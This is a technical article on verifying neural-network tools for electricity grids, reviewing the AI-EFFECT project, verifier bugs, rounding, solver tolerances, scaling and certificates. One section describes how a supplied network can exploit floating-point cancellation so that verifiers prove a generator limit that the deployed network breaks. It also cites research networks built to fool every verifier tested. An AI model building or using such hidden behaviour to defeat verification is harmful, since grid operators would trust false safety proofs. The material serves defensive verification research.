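The facility will connect existing laboratories in four countries. CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe’s energy transition*, an article on the European Commission's research website, describes their tasks. The Danish site will test the coordination of electricity and district heating, and the Dutch site will work on congestion in the transmission grid. The Portuguese site will deal with data sharing among consumers, and the German site with local distribution grids.

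According to the funding call on CORDIS, such facilities are for tools that have passed laboratory tests and now need testing in operational environments. In the order of work described here, a tool should therefore have been formally verified before it reaches them.

The project nevertheless plans its own certification procedures, "including interpretability and verification", with automated evaluation and public benchmarks, according to its CORDIS description. Fraunhofer, which leads the German site, adds on its *AI EFFECT* page that each use case will have its own testing method.

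Dognini, speaking for the coordinator in *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe's energy transition*, describes the work planned at three sites. The Danish site will cover forecasting and the operation of heating plants, with verification from the laboratory to the field. The Dutch site will produce a "verification package" with guidelines for using artificial grid models. At the German site, utilities will be able to check tools on laboratory equipment before trying them on a live grid.

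None of these plans specifies a verifier or what it should prove, so "verification" could mean formal proofs, tests on selected scenarios or both. The only specific technique in the plans for certification is the use of Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. It appears in Enlit World's *AI-EFFECT powering the future of energy with smarter testing*, an article by project leader Adrian Kelly. Shapley values can help an operator understand a surprising forecast, but they can't prove that no input leads to a forecast above the grid's capacity.

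In May 2026, the project's results page on CORDIS, *Artificial Intelligence Experimentation Facility For the Energy seCTor*, listed three publications and no other deliverables. The publications are a roadmap for machine learning in electrical networks, a demonstration of software that connects grid simulators, and a 2025 journal article by Giraud, Charles and colleagues. The list may be incomplete because an automatic search for further results had returned an error.

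Giraud and colleagues' work on training with worst-case bounds is the clearest formal verification result linked to the project, although it isn't on that list. They acknowledge AI-EFFECT as one of its funders. But they verified their networks on standard test grids, and CORDIS lists no model that has gone through certification at the facility.

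## Conditions under which a guarantee can be wrong

A proved bound applies to a mathematical description of the network, its inputs and the grid. The tool in the control room can still exceed the bound if the verifier contains an error or if the description doesn't match the software and equipment in use. The verifier still returns "proved" in these cases, so they are harder to notice than an unrealistic input domain, which mostly causes false alarms that an engineer can investigate.

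### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100 MW, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 7.6 watts apart, so each rounding shifts an output of that size by a few watts. A network adds up many rounded products, but a proof with a margin of 0.01 MW would normally cover the total error.

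Larger errors occur when very large numbers cancel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The exact answer is 1, but single precision can't represent 2^24 + 1, so it rounds the sum to 2^24 and returns 0. The order of operations matters, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in single precision.

An attacker can use this to hide behaviour from a verifier. Suppose a network sets a generator with a limit of 100 MW to

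80 + 50·(1 − s), with s = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

In real arithmetic, s is 1 and the output is 80 MW, so a verifier can prove that the generator stays within its limit. In single precision, s is 0 and the output is 130 MW. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Verifying at higher precision doesn't help, because the installed network still rounds.

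Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the attack matters most to an operator who buys a model from a supplier. One remedy is to fix the precision and the order of operations in the installed software and use interval arithmetic to bound the result for that order. This is difficult on a GPU, which may add numbers in a different order each time. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding error has a known limit.

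The `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the solver ignore rounding, and a query that uses it can't contain any other number type. Roy and colleagues included it to avoid declaring the many existing solvers that reason about real numbers non-compliant. The exact meaning of a `float32` query still depends on ONNX. A working group has been preparing a formal definition of part of ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date. The number type fixes only the precision, so an answer to a `float32` query could still be wrong for a GPU that varies the order of additions.

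### Hidden counterexamples

A bug in a verifier can also produce false proofs. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported a proof for every question in one benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

To catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* (called SoundBench in some papers), a set of networks trained to have counterexamples that only they know about. For half of the examples, they choose a random point near the edge of the permitted input range and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also train the network to resist attacks everywhere else and discard any counterexample that strong gradient attacks can find. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

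They tested four verifiers, some of them in two versions:

| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of an image with its average. The library handled these layers correctly only when they moved by exactly one patch width, and otherwise returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

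No verifier gave a false proof for a fully connected ReLU network, the usual type in grid proxies. But only 31 of the hidden counterexamples are in such networks, and the benchmark has no LSTMs. PyRAT may also have given no false proofs partly because it gives few proofs. On the simplest convolutional networks, it proved 25% of the normal examples, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

Zhou and colleagues include normal examples so that developers can't assume every property is false. The 2025 competition used a version without these examples, in which every question had a counterexample, according to Kaulen and colleagues. A tool could therefore avoid mistakes on that version by never claiming a proof.

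### Rounding in the safe direction

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, workshop paper, July 2026) proposes JET, a verifier that accounts for rounding at every step. JET stores each number as a range and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying that range by three gives 0.999 to 1.002, which still contains the true answer, 1.

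Constraint programming treats the network, the input domain and the negated property as one set of constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. The search also works backwards from the output. For example, if the output is 70 + max(0, d − 70) for demands between 60 and 100 MW, and JET is searching for an output of at least 97 MW, the ReLU must be at least 27, so JET can discard all demands below 97 MW. It then splits the remaining range in half and repeats the process on each half. If it can discard every piece, the property holds.

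Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine questions with known answers and switched off the attacks that other tools use to find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN then gave two false proofs on a CPU and one on a GPU. PyRAT gave two false proofs on a GPU, where it has no control over rounding. On a CPU, where it rounds safely, it gave no wrong answers but finished only one of the nine questions within five minutes.

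JET gave no wrong answers either, but it found counterexamples for two questions and timed out on the other seven. Because it produced no proofs, the test is little evidence of how reliable its proofs would be.

Tsao and Talbot blame the false proofs on rounding but don't trace them to a particular step, so the cause could also be a bug. Rounding is plausible because a counterexample in this benchmark must consist of exact zeros and ones, and any deviation breaks a limit.

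They also report that Gurobi's solution to a set of equations with sines and cosines was outside the range that contains the true solution. The largest difference was about 3 × 10^−14. This is a small inaccuracy in a problem without integer variables and doesn't show that Gurobi gives false proofs about networks.

### Tolerances and constants

Gurobi's default tolerances allow much larger errors than that. They let a constraint fail by up to 10^−6 and let a binary variable differ from 0 or 1 by up to 10^−5. A large constant magnifies the error in the binary variable. In the MILP encoding of a ReLU, h ≤ u·a should force h to zero when a = 0. If the solver accepts 0.00001 as zero and u is 100,000, h can still be 1 MW. With a tight bound of u = 30, h can be at most 0.0003 MW. This error usually makes the computed worst case too large, and running the input through the network itself exposes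 it.

The stopping rule can make the worst case look too small. By default, Gurobi stops when its best solution is within 0.01% of the upper bound. If the largest violation it has found is 1,000 MW, the true worst case could be 1,000.1 MW. The developer should therefore report the upper bound as the guarantee.

If the constant M in the optimality conditions of the two-level problem is too small, it removes valid inputs from the search for the worst extra cost, much as fixing ReLUs from sampled data can.

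Take the earlier two-generator grid, in which generator 1 costs 10 per MWh and can supply 80 MW, and generator 2 costs 30. Suppose a network sets generator 1 to

d − 2·max(0, d − 80)

and generator 2 supplies the rest. This is optimal up to a demand of 80 MW. At 100 MW, the network sets generator 1 to 60 MW instead of 80, which costs 400 more per hour than necessary. With M = 15, only a demand of 80 MW remains in the problem, as before, so the solver reports a worst extra cost of zero.

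This result could pass the check that Venzke and colleagues run after solving. The check can detect a constant that restricts the returned solution, but not one that has excluded a worse input, so passing it isn't enough to establish the guarantee.

Showing that M is large enough requires a proved limit on the multipliers. Here neither can exceed 20, the difference between the two generators' costs, so M = 20 is safe. Line limits can make the multipliers much larger, and there may be no simple formula for their maximum. When the quantity being bounded is extra cost, the compact formulation by Chen and colleagues avoids the problem because it has no multipliers. When it is the distance between decisions, many solvers let the user state directly that at most one of two quantities is nonzero, so the user doesn't have to choose a constant. Solving a few thousand ordinary DC-OPF problems is also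 a useful test, since a single sampled value above the bound proves the bound wrong.

### A different grid or a different scale

A proof about line flows assumes a particular set of lines. For example, suppose three buses are joined in a triangle by identical lines. A neural network sets the generator at bus 1 to 100 MW, the load at bus 2 is 120 MW, and the slack generator at bus 3 supplies the other 20 MW. The flow from bus 1 to bus 3 is 26.7 MW, well below that line's 60 MW limit. If the line between buses 1 and 2 is out of service, all 100 MW must flow from bus 1 to bus 3, exceeding the limit by 40 MW. The developer can let the solver choose which line is missing, as Chevalier and colleagues do for the N-1 criterion, or prove the property for each planned configuration. In operation, a program must check that the proof covers the current configuration.

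The linear DC approximation leaves out reactive power, which uses part of a line's capacity. Suppose a verifier proves that a line with a capacity of 60 MVA (megavolt-amperes, the unit for active and reactive power combined) never carries more than 58 MW of active power. If the line also carries 25 MVAr of reactive power, its total load is √(58² + 25²) = 63.2 MVA, which exceeds its capacity.

A stricter limit in the DC model can make up for this. If reactive flow never exceeds 30 MVAr, a limit of 50 MW keeps the total below 58.4 MVA. The margin depends on the 30 MVAr assumption and on the accuracy of the DC flows, so the developer should also run a full AC power flow at the worst loads found. Verifying the network with the AC equations, as Giraud and colleagues do, removes the approximation but gives looser bounds.

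Scaling errors are easier to prevent. Suppose a developer trained a network on the scaled input z = (d − 80)/20, which turns loads of 60 to 100 MW into values from −1 to 1, and verified it for every z in that range. The control software, however, uses a newer average load and calculates z = (d − 85)/20:

| Real load (MW) | z in training | z in operation | Load the network responds to (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
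| 60 | −1.00 | −1.25 | 55 |
| 65 | −0.75 | −1.00 | 60 |
| 80 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 95 |
| 105 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 100 |

The verified range of z now corresponds to loads of 65 to 105 MW, so the proof no longer covers loads between 60 and 65 MW. The mismatch also causes errors inside the verified range. At a load of 100 MW, the network sets the generators for 95 MW, so the slack generator has to supply another 5 MW. If the verifier proved that the slack generator never supplies more than 53 MW, it may now have to supply 58 MW, which is above its limit of 55 MW.

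The developer can prevent this by making the scaling a linear layer in the network file, then verifying and installing that same file. Output scaling, clamping and any code that fills in missing readings belong in the file too. Comparing the outputs of the installed software and the verified file on a few raw measurements would expose a mismatch like the one in the table.

### Changes after verification

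Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the new data covers a single day. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, changes them too, but the old proof sometimes leaves enough room. Take the network

output = 70 + h1 − 0.5·h2,

where h1 is at most 30 and h2 at most 10. Its proved maximum is 95 MW, and the limit is 97 MW. Suppose the developer rounds the weights of h1 and h2 to 8-bit values between −1 and 1. Each weight changes by at most 0.004, so the output changes by at most 0.004 × (30 + 10) = 0.16 MW and stays within the limit. With 4-bit values, each weight could change by 0.067 and the output by 2.7 MW, so the network needs a new proof.

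This calculation becomes too loose in a deep network, where later layers can magnify each change. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a direct comparison instead. The user declares a second network with the same structure but different weights, using the keyword `isomorphic-to`. A verifier can then look for an input at which the two outputs differ by more than 1.5 MW. If there is none, the old maximum of 95 MW implies that the new network's output cannot exceed 96.5 MW.

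The two networks may use different number types, but the language can't subtract a 16-bit number from a 32-bit one. To compare such networks, the user has to declare both as `real`, which ignores rounding during the calculation.

| Change | Does the old proof still hold? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No | New proof, or a proved limit on the difference |
| Quantization | Only if it leaves enough room | The same |
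| New input scaling | Not for the same loads | New proof that includes the scaling |
| Line out of service | For generator settings, but not for line flows | New proof for the flows |
| Lower generator limit | Yes | Compare the proved maximum with the new limit |
| New hardware or software library | For the real-number network | Check the rounding and replay test inputs |
| Loads outside the domain | Yes, but it doesn't cover them | Use a solver, or prove a larger domain |

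### Proofs that another program can check

A certificate records the choices a verifier made in a proof, so that a small, separate program can repeat the calculation without searching.

For the network above, with h1 = max(0, d − 70), h2 = max(0, d − 90) and demands between 60 and 100 MW, the certificate for the limit of 97 MW could consist of the two lines from the α-CROWN example:

h1 ≤ 0.75(d − 60) and h2 ≥ 0.6(d − 90).

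The checker confirms that both lines are valid and substitutes them, which gives an output of at most 52 + 0.45d, or exactly 97 MW at d = 100. The checker can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding error. If a bug made the verifier use a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.6, the verifier would report a bound of 94 MW, which is below the true maximum of 95 MW. The checker would reject that slope because it can't be more than 1.

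A branch-and-bound proof needs a record like this for every case, so its certificate can be very large. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole domain. Checking a certificate can reveal a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA, but not a scaling mismatch or a missing power line, because the checker uses the same description of the neural network and the grid as the verifier.

Few verifiers produce certificates, and the annual competition doesn't yet require them. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 method and note that it is specific to one verifier. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on certificates, the latest a 2026 paper by the developers of NeuralSAT.

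Without certificates, the competition can count answers as proofs when they aren't. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones and may answer "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but the competition counted 204 of them as proofs and recorded only two incorrect results for the tool.

Until certificates are common, an operator can repeat important proofs with a second verifier that shares no code with the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have been a suitable pair, because the bug in their shared library led both to accept the same false properties.
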